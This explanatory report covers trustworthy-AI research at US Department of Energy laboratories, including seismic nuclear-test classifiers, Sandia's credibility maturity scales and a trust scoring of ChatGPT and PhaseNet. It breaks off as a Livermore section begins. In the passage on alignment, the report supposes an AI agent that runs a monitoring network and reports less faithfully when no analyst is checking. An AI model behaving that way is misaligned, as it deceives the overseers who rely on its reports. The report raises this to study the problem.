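# Trustworthy, Explainable and Robust AI Research at the US Department of Energy Laboratories

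## The laboratories and what they mean by trustworthy AI

The US Department of Energy (DOE) supports 17 national laboratories, whose work runs from particle physics to the design of nuclear weapons. Staff at several of them study whether people can rely on AI systems in science and national security. This subject is usually called trustworthy AI, meaning AI whose accuracy, limits, failures and security people know well enough to justify relying on it for a stated use. The use matters because a model good enough to prioritize an analyst's queue may be far from good enough to make the final decision.

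### Who runs the laboratories

The government owns the sites and contractors run them, an arrangement that dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, lists the contractors for 16 of the 17 laboratories. Federal employees run the other one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Contractors are exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring, which presumably helps the laboratories compete with AI companies for people. The contracts can last for decades. Battelle, a nonprofit research company, has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964.

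Three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive, and Sandia engineers most of the rest of the weapon. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) describes its core responsibility as the safety, security and effectiveness of the stockpile, including an annual assessment of the active weapons. The Office of Science, which funds basic research for DOE, oversees ten laboratories, according to *Nuclear Basics*, a fact sheet from the supplier Curtiss-Wright. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Pacific Northwest are among them. These laboratories host large instruments and computers that outside researchers can use. All 17 DOE laboratories now take part in the Genesis Mission, through which the department hopes to speed up research with AI, but their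 everyday missions still differ widely.

### Who pays for the research

The relevant funding sources are NNSA programmes, the Office of Science, work for other agencies and companies, and Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), which a laboratory may spend on research it chooses. The table shows their shares of the cost base at the six laboratories with the most visible work on trustworthy AI, rounded to the nearest percent. It draws on the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). Other DOE offices, mostly those for energy technology, account for the rest of each cost base.

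| Laboratory | Operator | Cost base, fiscal 2025 | NNSA | Office of Science | Outside customers | LDRD spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | A Honeywell subsidiary | $4.84 billion | 63% | 2% | 29% | $265 million |
| Los Alamos | Triad (Battelle, Texas A&M, University of California) | $4.10 billion | 87% | 3% | 7% | $227 million |
| Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | $2.99 billion | 78% | 3% | 15% | $177 million |
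| Oak Ridge | UT-Battelle | $2.13 billion | 15% | 50% | 17% | $65 million |
| Pacific Northwest | Battelle | $1.58 billion | 28% | 18% | 27% | $47 million |
| Argonne | UChicago Argonne | $1.21 billion | 9% | 59% | 10% | $34 million |

The Office of Science oversees Pacific Northwest, but the laboratory does more work for NNSA than for the Office of Science. A laboratory's overseeing office is therefore a poor guide to what its AI researchers work on.

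Each laboratory funds LDRD by adding a percentage to the cost of all its work, including work for outside agencies, and its managers choose which projects to support from the pool. Congress requires the three NNSA weapons laboratories to set aside between 5 and 7 percent of their national security money and lets the others set aside up to 6 percent. In fiscal 2025 the combined pool came to $1.01 billion across 2,648 projects, and those three laboratories spent two-thirds of it. The Institute for Progress' *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025) likens the laboratories to independent investors that put early money into ideas headquarters may fund later. LDRD lets a few staff start trustworthy AI research that no programme has requested. Laboratories such as Oak Ridge National Laboratory publish summaries of finished projects.

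NNSA programmes fund research that serves a particular mission. The Advanced Simulation and Computing programme pays for the computer models that support the weapons stockpile. *AI for Security* (Oldfield, 2022), a talk by a Sandia manager, lists the aims of the programme's machine-learning initiative, including learning from sparse data and "validated and explainable machine learning". Public results from this work tend to present general methods with stand-in data. For instance, the talk's slide on spotting aged weapon components shows a "notional" measurement.

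NNSA is a weapons agency, but its nonproliferation research office funds work on detecting other countries' nuclear tests, and much of that work is open. *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination* (2024), a paper with Livermore support, acknowledges the office's funding and credits a public archive for all its data.

The Office of Science mostly wants results that other scientists can check and build on, so its researchers ask whether a model's predictions are scientifically sound, and they usually publish. Laboratories also work on problems brought by outside customers, but according to Gallo, the rules allow this only when the private sector lacks the capability. The Defense Department is by far the largest of these customers at Sandia, at $1.29 billion in fiscal 2025. The sensitivity of its data can limit what researchers publish. Oldfield, for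 example, said the data for automatic target recognition exist at several levels of sensitivity.

### Why the subject came up early

In 1990, Livermore researchers Dowla, Taylor and Anderson trained a neural network to distinguish earthquakes from past nuclear explosions at the Nevada Test Site, and it classified 97 percent of cases correctly. That accuracy was impressive but far short of what weapons work demands. In the talk *Machine Learning in the Presence of Noise*, Rajamanickam (2020) said that Sandia typically designs to "Five 9's" of reliability, or 99.999 percent. A classifier that is right 98 percent of the time errs 2,000 times as often as that standard allows. Rajamanickam also listed life-or-death applications and unrepeatable experiments among Sandia's needs.

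Real test data are scarce. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992, and Oldfield noted that for some proliferation problems "physical models and ground truth may not exist". (Ground truth is the known correct answer used to score a model.) A laboratory studying clandestine nuclear tests cannot collect more examples when it has too few, whereas a commercial developer often can.

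Adversaries make this worse. In Oldfield's account of target recognition, they disguise their equipment and withhold the capabilities that would reveal it, so the training data leave out the cases that matter most.

The weapons laboratories also had experience deciding how far to trust a simulation. As Popular Science's *How an underground explosion in Nevada will help the US* recounts, the end of live testing left them to maintain the arsenal with computer simulations, backed by data from nearly five decades of tests. Because they could not repeat those tests to check a simulation, Sandia used a formal procedure, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, to grade the evidence behind it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* describes an NNSA-funded project that uses this procedure as a guide for machine learning on expensive, limited data. Sandia staff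 have since proposed a Trust Calibration Maturity Model for AI systems more generally.

Industry had no strong reason to do this work for the laboratories. In *Artificial Intelligence for Mission*, Lawrence (2024) argues that Los Alamos needs its own expertise to apply industry's solutions and "to solve problems they won't."

### A classifier for nuclear-test signals

The field's basic concepts are easier to tell apart when they are applied to a single system, such as a model that flags possible nuclear tests in seismic data.

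Seismic stations record ground motion continuously. When several of them detect a disturbance at about the same time, an algorithm at the International Data Centre in Vienna, which serves the treaty banning nuclear tests, groups the detections into a candidate event. According to *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), human experts then reject many of these candidates as false. The waves from a real event help show whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. An explosion pushes outward and produces mainly compressional (P) waves, while a slipping fault also produces strong shear (S) waves. A high ratio of P to S amplitude therefore points to an explosion.

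Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, built a classifier at Livermore with two branches. One is a neural network that reduces 50 seconds of ground motion from a single station to 128 numbers, and the other takes the P/S ratio. The model combines the two and outputs the probabilities of an earthquake and an explosion. The data came from four field experiments in the western United States that included about 90 chemical explosions in total. The team cut each recording at 21 slightly different starting points, which produced 178,059 explosion records from those same explosions.

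They scored the model by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen explosion gets a higher explosion score than a randomly chosen earthquake. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. On new records from the training regions, the model scored 0.99, against 0.872 for the P/S ratio alone, but this result does not establish whether anyone should rely on the model.

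**Explainability** covers methods that give a person reasons for a model's output, often by showing which parts of the input mattered. Here an analyst would want to know why the model labelled this record an explosion. Kong and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which starts from the last layer of the network that still has a time axis. This layer consists of many "feature maps" A₁, A₂ and so on, and Grad-CAM computes how much the explosion score y would change with a small change in each of their values. Averaging these gradients over map k gives its weight αₖ. The heatmap is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ), stretched to the length of the recording, and it is high where the signal raised the score.

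The heatmaps peaked at and between the P and S waves for earthquakes, and at the P wave for nearby explosions. Seismologists would have chosen much the same places, which is reassuring because such a network might instead have learned something about where or when the training events occurred. But a heatmap only shows which parts of the record the network used as evidence; it doesn't show what the network computed from them. The late part of the P wave mattered in one version of the model but not in another, and the team called its interpretation preliminary.

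**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Kong and colleagues tested for it by training on three regions and scoring the model on the fourth. The neural network's performance fell markedly, with or without the P/S branch. The simple ratio's performance fell only slightly, and adding the ratio to the network gave the best results in every new region. *Convolutional Neural Networks versus P/S Amplitude Ratios* reports that a network trained on US events scored below 90 percent at the Kiruna mine in Sweden. Kiruna has different rock, and its blasts go off in rapid sequence and at far greater depth, but the comparison could not separate these explanations. Srivastava (2026) still lists poor performance outside the training region among the weaknesses of purely data-driven seismic models. Distribution shift is an inherent problem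 for test-ban monitoring, since the next country to test may do so where no one has ever recorded an explosion.

**Uncertainty quantification** means estimating how far a prediction may be wrong, and why. The uncertainty may come from noise that more data would not remove (aleatoric) or from ignorance that more data could reduce (epistemic). Analysts want a model's stated confidence to be low in both cases, but ordinary networks often give high confidence anyway. *Confidence Baselines for Seismic Event Discrimination* (Linville, 2020) examines whether a Sandia classifier's confidence could be used to decide which events need human review. An ordinary network was 97.8 percent accurate, but at a conservative threshold none of its single-station labels could be accepted without review. Networks trained with a modified method were about as accurate, and 59 to 67 percent of their labels met the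 threshold.

In *Assessing the Limits of Predictive Uncertainty in Seismic Event Discrimination*, Garcia, Linville and Catanach (2022) tried a more principled approach, a Bayesian neural network, which replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. The distribution follows Bayes' rule, p(w|x) = p(x|w)p(w)/p(x), where w stands for the weights and x for the data. Drawing many sets of weights gives many predictions, and their spread measures the uncertainty. Nobody can compute p(x) exactly for a large network, so the team compared two approximations on a small two-dimensional dataset of quarry blasts and earthquakes. Variational inference was faster but still gave overconfident answers in regions with no data. Markov chain Monte Carlo was confident only where data existed and reached 99 percent accuracy, but took six hours to train instead of one. On a full-sized network, the team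 made only the last part Bayesian because making the whole network Bayesian was too complex.

**Adversarial robustness** is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters the input to fool it. Distribution shift, by contrast, can happen by accident. The standard attack nudges every number in the input in the direction that most increases the model's error: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), where L is the error and ε is the size of the nudge. Linville's modified training used records altered this way, but to improve the model's confidence estimates, not to defend against attacks. A state hiding a test could carry out this exact attack only by breaking into the data stream. It would more plausibly shape the explosion itself, perhaps to resemble a mine blast. A monitoring agency can therefore infer rather little about a model's robustness to physical deception from good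 results against the mathematical attack.

The terms **verification and validation** come from simulation. Verification checks that people built the model correctly, and validation checks that it matches the real world well enough for its use. For the classifier, verification includes checking code and labels, since one of the four regional catalogues in Kong's study listed six borehole shots as earthquakes. Validation needs real explosions, and its results hold only for conditions like those tested. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025), Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos scaled down recordings of Nevada explosions and inserted them into recordings of earthquakes. A detector that found a 1.7-ton buried explosion 97 percent of the time found it only 37 percent of the time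 when an earthquake overlapped it, so validating the detector only on recordings without overlapping earthquakes would have greatly overestimated its reliability. That detector matches waveforms and is not a neural network. Monitors also look for radioactive traces in the air, so an earthquake would probably not hide a nuclear test completely.

The explosions in Kong's data were also all chemical. In *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning*, Barama and Kong (2025) describe a later Livermore classifier for underground nuclear explosions. It uses old seismograms, some originally on paper or film, and they single out unusual explosions as cases it might misclassify.

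**AI assurance** is the gathering of evidence that a system will perform acceptably in a stated use. It draws on all the work above, and whether that evidence is enough depends on the use. The evidence for the seismic classifiers might already support using them to rank events for an analyst's attention, but it would not support letting a model dismiss an event without human review. Linville noted that final decisions about an event's source typically require humans.

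### Two ideas from research on frontier models

Researchers who study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, use two other concepts that are easy to confuse with the ones above.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations to find out how they produce its behaviour. Researchers applying it to the seismic classifier would go beyond the heatmap and look for units that respond to P and S waves, work out whether these combine into something like a P/S ratio, and then alter them to see whether the output changes as predicted. Kong and colleagues have indirect evidence: supplying the ratio separately improved the model in new regions, which suggests that the network had not fully learned to compute it. This evidence comes only from the model's performance, and nobody examined the network's internal computations to check.

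Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it could do otherwise unnoticed. The seismic classifier hardly raises this issue, because it only turns a waveform into two probabilities and its errors don't come from pursuing some other goal. The issue would matter more for an AI agent that ran the whole monitoring network, chose which events to pass on and wrote the reports. Its operators would need to know whether it reported as faithfully when no analyst was checking, and they could not learn that from high accuracy on a test set.

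### The limits of the public record

Much of the laboratories' work is classified, and the open part is not a random sample. The seismic studies are public partly because they use public recordings of chemical blasts and earthquakes. Readers cannot learn from them which models, if any, the US government runs on its own monitoring data. For weapons work, the public often sees only a slide deck that has passed a release review and that describes the method but leaves the application vague. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a laboratory with no published work on a problem has ignored it or studied it extensively.

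The word "group" is also ambiguous. It can mean a standing unit with a manager and a budget, such as the scientific machine learning department that Oldfield ran at Sandia. It can mean a funded project that may end when its funding does, such as Sandia's work on credibility. Or it can mean a few people who keep publishing together, like the Livermore seismologists around Kong. The laboratories' web pages seldom make clear which kind they are describing. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL*, for example, uses the phrase "trust, validation and responsible use", which could describe the work of five people or fifty.

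## Sandia's work on the credibility of machine learning

Much of Sandia's public research on trustworthy AI tries to extend the laboratory's formal methods for judging simulations to models that learn from data.

### The Trusted AI Strategic Initiative

In *Artificial Intelligence for Scientific and High Performance Computing at Sandia*, Feddema (2020), a senior manager at Sandia, announced a five-year research initiative on trusted AI. Feddema reported that machine learning had already produced good results. Simplified models ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the simulations they imitated and were only 1 percent less accurate. A neural network found defects in X-ray scans of components in seconds, where a person would have needed hours. But Feddema argued that high-consequence uses needed more research in five areas: the mathematical foundations of AI, uncertainty quantification, models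 that build in physics or expert knowledge, learning from scarce or poor data, and defence against data tampering.

By November 2021 the initiative had three branches, according to *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative* (Feddema, 2021), a talk given at a workshop at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One branch was still mathematical foundations, another covered efficient and secure systems, and the third, on usability and trust, studied the people who use AI and whether to automate a given task at all. The initiative coordinated projects that mostly had their own funding, much of it from LDRD. Feddema counted 126 LDRD projects with a significant AI component in fiscal 2021, up from 80 the year before. The later count also included projects that only made heavy use of AI, so the real growth was probably smaller. Many of the projects counted were presumably not about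 trust.

Feddema's examples include a project led by Mohammad Khalil on transfer learning, which reuses a model trained on plentiful data for a related problem with little data. Khalil's team studied when this is safe and how much of the old model to carry over. Gary Saavedra's project looked for signs of tampering in streams of data, on the theory that a sequence of inputs reveals more than a single input. David Stracuzzi's project dealt with the difference between a prediction and a decision. A decision also depends on the consequences of each kind of error and on whether there is time to gather more information.

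The initiative's roadmap to 2025 was largely a list of open questions, including what guarantees would justify using AI for high-consequence decisions, how to handle adversaries who change tactics abruptly, and how to measure performance when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers also wanted measures of trustworthiness that could "predict user trust", which is different from predicting errors because people can trust a bad model.

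The initiative later took on a more concrete goal. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) gives Sandia's five-year aim as progress towards a certification process for trusted AI. *Toward Certifying Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Darling, Milewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a process might work. Developers would put a model through a series of yes/no checks, such as whether an input lies outside the training data or whether the incoming data have drifted. They would choose the threshold for each check by weighing competing goals. The team, which came from eight Sandia departments including software engineering and cognitive science, judged existing methods of assessing credibility "necessary but insufficient for certification". It had not settled how to decide when a model is good enough for its use.

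Stracuzzi was leading the initiative by July 2025, when INCOSE's *A Systems Perspective on Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced a talk on five years of the initiative's work. The certification process was still under development then, and public sources do not show that Sandia has finished it. It is unclear from Sandia's web pages whether the initiative continues under the same name. Sandia National Laboratories' *Artificial Intelligence at Sandia* lists "trusted AI" among three focus areas, while the otherwise identical introduction to Sandia National Laboratories' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists "secure AI" instead, and neither page is dated. Sandia was still using the older phrase in May 2026, when Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026) applied it to tools for computer-aided design and 3D printing.

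### Grading the evidence for a simulation

The certification effort builds on the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano designed at Sandia for simulations of physical systems (*Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, 2007). Assessors score a simulation from 0 to 3 on each of six elements, always for one stated application. Level 0 suits early exploratory studies with little at stake, Level 1 supports design work, and Level 2 supports component qualification. Level 3 is for decisions, such as certification, that rest on the simulation itself.

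| Element | Evidence at Level 0 | Evidence at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Little or no detail of the real system | Every part modelled as built, down to gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and materials | Unknown or purely empirical models | Models based on physics, with minimal tuning to data |
| Code verification | Minimal software testing | All important algorithms tested against rigorous benchmark solutions |
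| Solution verification | Numerical errors large or unknown | Numerical errors shown to be small for all important outputs |
| Validation | Few or no comparisons with measurements | Accuracy measured for all important outputs, in conditions directly relevant to the use |
| Uncertainty quantification | One calculation, with uncertainty ignored | Noise and ignorance both treated comprehensively |

Level 3 also requires independent peer review on every row. A team that meets only some of a level's requirements can receive a fractional score such as 1.5.

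Both kinds of verification depend on how quickly a numerical method's error shrinks as its grid gets finer. A simulation code divides space into a grid and solves the equations approximately at each point. If the grid spacing is h, the error should shrink as E ≈ Chᵖ, where C is a constant and p is known for the method. With p = 2, halving the spacing should cut the error to about a quarter. To check the code, developers run it on a problem with a known exact solution, which requires no experiment. If the error falls more slowly than predicted, they look for a mistake.

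Oberkampf and colleagues stressed that the scores rate the work behind a simulation, and that a higher score does not necessarily mean a more accurate prediction. In one of their examples, a team with a score of 0 for uncertainty quantification runs several simulations with different weld strengths and finds that the results vary widely. This raises the score to 1. It does not change the accuracy of the original prediction, but the person relying on that prediction now knows that it depends heavily on weld strength.

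### Carrying the method over to machine learning

A purely empirical model scores 0 for physics in the 2007 table. A neural network fitted to data with no physics built in is such a model, so under the original table it could never qualify for use in a serious decision. Sandia's scientific machine learning credibility team, which includes Acquesta, therefore had to change some of the table's elements. Oldfield (2023) presented the team's work to an NNSA audience as an example of what the weapons laboratories need.

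The team started with scientific machine learning, in which a learned model replaces, corrects or speeds up a simulation. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* presents the adapted elements as questions. Data replaces geometry, and the question is whether the training and testing examples represent the population on which the model will be used. For physics, the questions are which physical phenomena the model must preserve and whether it captures them. Code verification becomes a check on software quality. Validation still means comparing predictions with measurements held back from training, and uncertainty quantification now includes asking which sources of uncertainty can be reduced.

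The list in Sandia News replaces the original table's solution verification with "solution explainability", meaning whether the model's customers can understand its results. This substitution is doubtful because solution verification estimates the size of a numerical error, while an explanation usually identifies the inputs that influenced an answer, and a model can have a clear explanation and still have a large error. Acquesta's version lists explainability and "code/solution evaluation" as separate elements, and describes the latter as one of the hardest to define.

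The difficulty, as Acquesta put it, is that "ML models do not start with equations". A network trained to spot faulty components from examples has no exact solution to compare with, and nobody knows in advance how fast its error should fall. The error depends on the amount of data, the size of the network and how well the training went, and these effects are hard to separate. If doubling the data barely reduces the error, the cause could be a bug, noisy labels or an unlucky training run. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) treats the lack of known convergence rates as a central obstacle to verifying such models. The paper, by one Sandia researcher and three university colleagues, makes 16 recommendations for building and documenting them.

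A theorem guarantees that a large enough network can approximate essentially any continuous function as closely as desired. But Acquesta noted that this is not enough in practice, because training may never find the right weights. It can settle in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the fit worse, even though very different weights would fit much better.

The problem is less severe when known equations underlie the task. If a network imitates a simulation, its developers can run the simulation again and compare the results. If it is supposed to solve a known equation, they can substitute its output into the equation and measure how far the two sides differ. This is a good reason to start with scientific machine learning, but the methods may not extend to image classifiers or language models, which have no such equation.

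Mixed models fall in between. Acquesta's main example was an epidemic model of the form dx/dt = f(x) + N(x), where x is the number of people in each stage of infection, f comes from standard epidemiology, and N is a neural network that learns what f leaves out, such as the effect of quarantine. The correction can make the model fit far better, but it adds uncertainty about the network's weights and design to the original model's uncertainty about infection rates. An analyst must then combine these into one estimate. Acquesta has asked when the benefits of such models outweigh the difficulty of judging their credibility. The answer presumably depends on how badly the equations perform without the correction.

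### What disagreement between models adds

Ahmad Rushdi's project for stockpile surveillance, which Sandia National Laboratories described in 2021, uses a machine learning model to classify components from signals that engineers record while operating the components without damaging them. The team wanted to separate the model's uncertainty due to noise from its uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, so that it could direct further sampling and computing at reducing the second.

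One common way to do this is to train several models and compare their answers. Suppose three models estimate the probability that a component is defective as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and all three estimate 0.5 for a second component. The average is 0.5 for both, so anyone who sees only the average will treat the components alike.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability p, in bits: H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit at p = 0.5, as for a fair coin toss, and about 0.47 bits at 0.9 or 0.1. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the three models' average prediction. Subtracting the average of their individual entropies leaves the uncertainty that comes from their disagreement.

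| Models' probabilities | Total entropy | Average entropy of the models | Entropy from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 bit | about 0.65 bits | about 0.35 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The split matters little if the engineer has to decide immediately. Suppose missing a defect costs three times as much as discarding a good component. If p is the probability of a defect, the expected cost is 3p for keeping a component and 1 − p for discarding it. The engineer should therefore discard any component with p above 0.25, which includes both of these.

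With more time, the engineer could collect labelled examples of components similar to the first, which might resolve the disagreement between the models. If the retrained models agreed on 0.1, the engineer should keep the component. More examples would probably not help with the second component, because the models' outputs agree and indicate that its signal is ambiguous. The money would be better spent on a different measurement, such as an X-ray. Stracuzzi's project was about including choices like these in the decision.

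However, low disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models that learn from the same data in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes. Three such models can agree on an input unlike anything in their training data and all be wrong. The calculation captures only the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement among the chosen models.

### Rating explanations

The same credibility team has drafted a separate scale for methods that explain a model's output. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations should be checked too, because developers often use them to win trust. Its table keeps Levels 0 to 3 and has four rows.

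The row on explanations requires none at Level 0, some at Level 1, and explanations that someone has also assessed at Level 2. At Level 3, both the explanations and their assessment must be comprehensive. Levels 2 and 3 require explanations of single predictions as well as of the model's overall behaviour. Another row requires developers who use a black-box model to justify not using a simpler one that people can read directly, with more rigour as the stakes rise. The remaining rows cover peer review, which must come from outside the institution at Level 3, and how far developers merely assume that the model uses scientifically reasonable relationships.

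The requirement to assess explanations is the most useful part of the draft. Seismologists found the heatmaps from Kong's seismic classifier reasonable, but that would probably earn only Level 1, because a reasonable-looking heatmap may not reflect how the model made its prediction. A stronger test would remove the highlighted part of the signal and check whether the prediction changed as expected. Similar questions apply to other Sandia work, such as Uma Balakrishnan's use of SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the inputs. ASME's *Methods for Uncertainty Quantification, Sensitivity Analysis, and Prediction 2* lists a talk by Balakrishnan on using SHAP to interpret models of turbulence.

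Goode's team acknowledged that the field has no agreed standards for explanations and few tools for testing them. *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, by Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, still described the levels as provisional in March 2025, and the team hoped to develop its own tests. Until such tests exist, a reviewer has little basis for telling Level 2 from Level 3.

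### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

A third scale is for people who use AI systems and covers both language models and scientific models. Steinmetz (2024), in *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems*, presented an early version with seven dimensions and tried it on ChatGPT 3.5. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness of AI*, reduced these to five by merging bias with robustness, and safety with security. Seven of the 2025 paper's nine authors work at Sandia, including Lisa Linville, who studied the confidence of seismic classifiers, and the other two are from Los Alamos.

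The aim is for users to trust a system as much as it deserves and no more. Scoring begins with a particular user and task, because an analyst checking compliance with a nuclear agreement needs stronger evidence than a curious student. Each dimension then receives a level from 1 to 4. Level 1 means nobody has addressed the dimension in a useful way, Level 2 means basic steps have been taken, Level 3 means the analysis is systematic, and Level 4 means it is comprehensive and includes how people and the AI work together. To receive a level, a system must meet all of that level's criteria. There is no overall score, and the team expects that most systems will be unable to reach Level 4.

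Steinmetz and colleagues scored two systems as examples. One was ChatGPT, running GPT-4, for answering a nonproliferation analyst's questions about nuclear science. The other was a set of PhaseNet models, neural networks that mark when seismic waves arrive at a station, for use on recordings from Italy.

| Dimension | Main requirements for Level 3 | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | Systematic tests on the actual task, with some estimate of uncertainty | 2 | 3 |
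| Bias and robustness | Several kinds measured on the actual task; users told when to avoid the system | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Users can roughly but faithfully predict the system; experts have studied its mechanism systematically | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Red-teamed protection against misuse; confidential inputs; known training data | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | Formal usability tests and comprehensive documentation | 3 | 1 |

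ChatGPT received its only 3 for its interface. It received 2 for performance. It did well on ScienceQA, a general science test, but the analyst's task was different. The team knew of only one public set of nuclear-science questions, with 100 items, and ChatGPT gave users no measure of its uncertainty. It received 1 for transparency because OpenAI keeps the model's weights private, which rules out many ways of studying it. ChatGPT could explain its answers when asked, but the paper warns that such explanations often do not match the process that produced the answer. On safety and security, ChatGPT had strong guardrails and OpenAI had red-teamed it, but outsiders could not verify the results, and every question went to the company's servers.

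PhaseNet's profile was almost the reverse. Researchers compared models trained on different parts of the Italian data and estimated that the system found 80 percent of wave arrivals, plus or minus 5 percentage points. This estimate earned PhaseNet a 3 for performance. Anyone could inspect the weights and retrain the models, so experts could form a rough picture of how they worked. But the system had no protection against tampering or misuse, and using it required programming skills.

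PhaseNet scored 1 for bias and robustness and ChatGPT scored 2, but the scores do not show that ChatGPT is more robust. Researchers had identified and measured some of PhaseNet's biases, but nobody had measured its robustness, and that one missing test was enough to keep it at Level 1. ChatGPT's score rested on studies that used other kinds of questions, on warnings shown to users, and on seventh place in a public ranking of chatbots. These are weak evidence of how it would handle an unusual question on uranium enrichment.

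Some scores also depend on things outside the model. PhaseNet would have reached Level 2 for usability, with no change to the networks, if people had used it through SeisBench, an existing software package. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors might well score higher for performance. The objections about private weights and sending questions to a company would still apply to any closed model that a company hosts.

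### Do the scores predict failures?

A maturity score would be most valuable if models with low scores failed more often. No public study appears to have tested this for any of Sandia's scales. The best available evidence is mixed and comes from Sandia's own review of the original maturity model after six years of use.

In *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues (2013) set out to address concerns that different teams applied the model inconsistently and that the results had little apparent effect. They rewrote the model's descriptions, trained a group of experts for about nine hours and tried the new version on four weapons projects, including one on the B61 bomb. The teams valued the process because it made them talk to each other and to the people who would use the simulations, and because it drew their attention to uncertainty.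 But one complaint from the trials was that the model was "too complicated, too subjective", and some participants thought that such a formal assessment was premature. It was also difficult to agree on scores.

Hills and colleagues also removed the word "maturity" from the column headings because people took it to imply a grade, and wrote that grading had never really been the goal. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, Swiler and Knupp likewise describe the model as a communication tool that must come with a discussion of the supporting evidence. Yet the newer scales for explanations and for trust both have "maturity" in their titles. Users may well misread these scales as grades too, especially if they see the numbers without reading the reasons for them.

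Subjectivity is a problem for the newer scales too. Steinmetz and colleagues admit that some of their criteria are subjective, and they recommend that an expert familiar with the system do the scoring. That expert knows the system best but may want it to look good. The paper gives one set of scores for each system, so readers cannot tell whether a second expert would agree. Elsewhere, a subcommittee of ASME, a professional society for mechanical engineers, is drafting a credibility framework for machine learning. ASME's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* raises the question of how one framework can cover so many applications and still be useful for each.

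There is still a reasonable case for the scores. A 0 for validation is informative because it means nobody has properly compared the model with reality. A 3 is harder to interpret, because it shows that competent people looked for problems in several places and had outsiders review the work, which should reduce the chance of failure by an unknown amount. The original table also reserves Level 3 for conditions "directly relevant to the application", so a team that validated a model only in easy conditions should not receive a 3. But assessors can apply that rule only to conditions they have thought of. The scores are therefore more useful for finding neglected work than for certifying that a model is safe.

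Seismology would be a better field than weapons work for testing the scores against outcomes, because serious weapons failures are rare and researchers cannot reproduce the most important conditions. Several experts could independently score a dozen seismic classifiers. Researchers could then run the classifiers on regions absent from their training data and check whether those with low robustness scores had large drops in accuracy. The study would also show how closely the experts agreed. It would take fairly little work, because the models and many of the recordings are already public.

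### Language models

Published Sandia research from 2025 and 2026 on alignment or the internals of language models is hard to find, although some may not be public. The trust calibration paper by Steinmetz and colleagues comes closest. They say that, for some tasks, the highest level of transparency may require an understanding of a model's mechanisms that is only on the horizon. They call sparse autoencoders promising. These secondary networks break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often recognise, such as a concept for the Golden Gate Bridge. Steinmetz and colleagues cite this research from outside the laboratories but don't add an experiment of their own.

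Sandia's visible work on language models is mostly about using them with sensitive information. At the 2026 expo, Siva Rajamanickam spoke about federated language models for NNSA data, an approach that generally lets several sites train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Sandia staff have also tested models for dangerous capabilities in a biosafety red-teaming pilot with Livermore.

In February 2025 a Sandia team submitted a patent on a method for checking language models' answers. Sandia described it as a response to the models' tendency to produce incorrect information. The method uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them, to give the model trusted information and then check its answers automatically. This could catch a false statement about a reactor even if nobody knew why the model made it. The method would presumably work only for facts in the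 graph, and much of an analyst's work concerns facts that nobody has yet established.

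## Lawrence Livermore's work on robustness and language-model safety

While Sandia's researchers mostly study how to judge the evidence for a model, those who publish most on trustworthy AI at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) have focused more on attacking models and trying to build ones that withstand attack. They publish at the main machine-learning conferences, usually with university partners, and have extended their work from image classifiers to language models.

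### People and projects

The core of this research is in Livermore's Center for Applied Scientific Computing. In 2021 LLNL profiled a team there led by Jayaraman Thiagarajan, Rushil Anirudh, Bhavya Kailkhura and Peer-Timo Bremer. The team had just placed three papers at a leading AI conference with the help of six Arizona State University students. Bremer called it a small team and contrasted it with companies that employ staff to publish.

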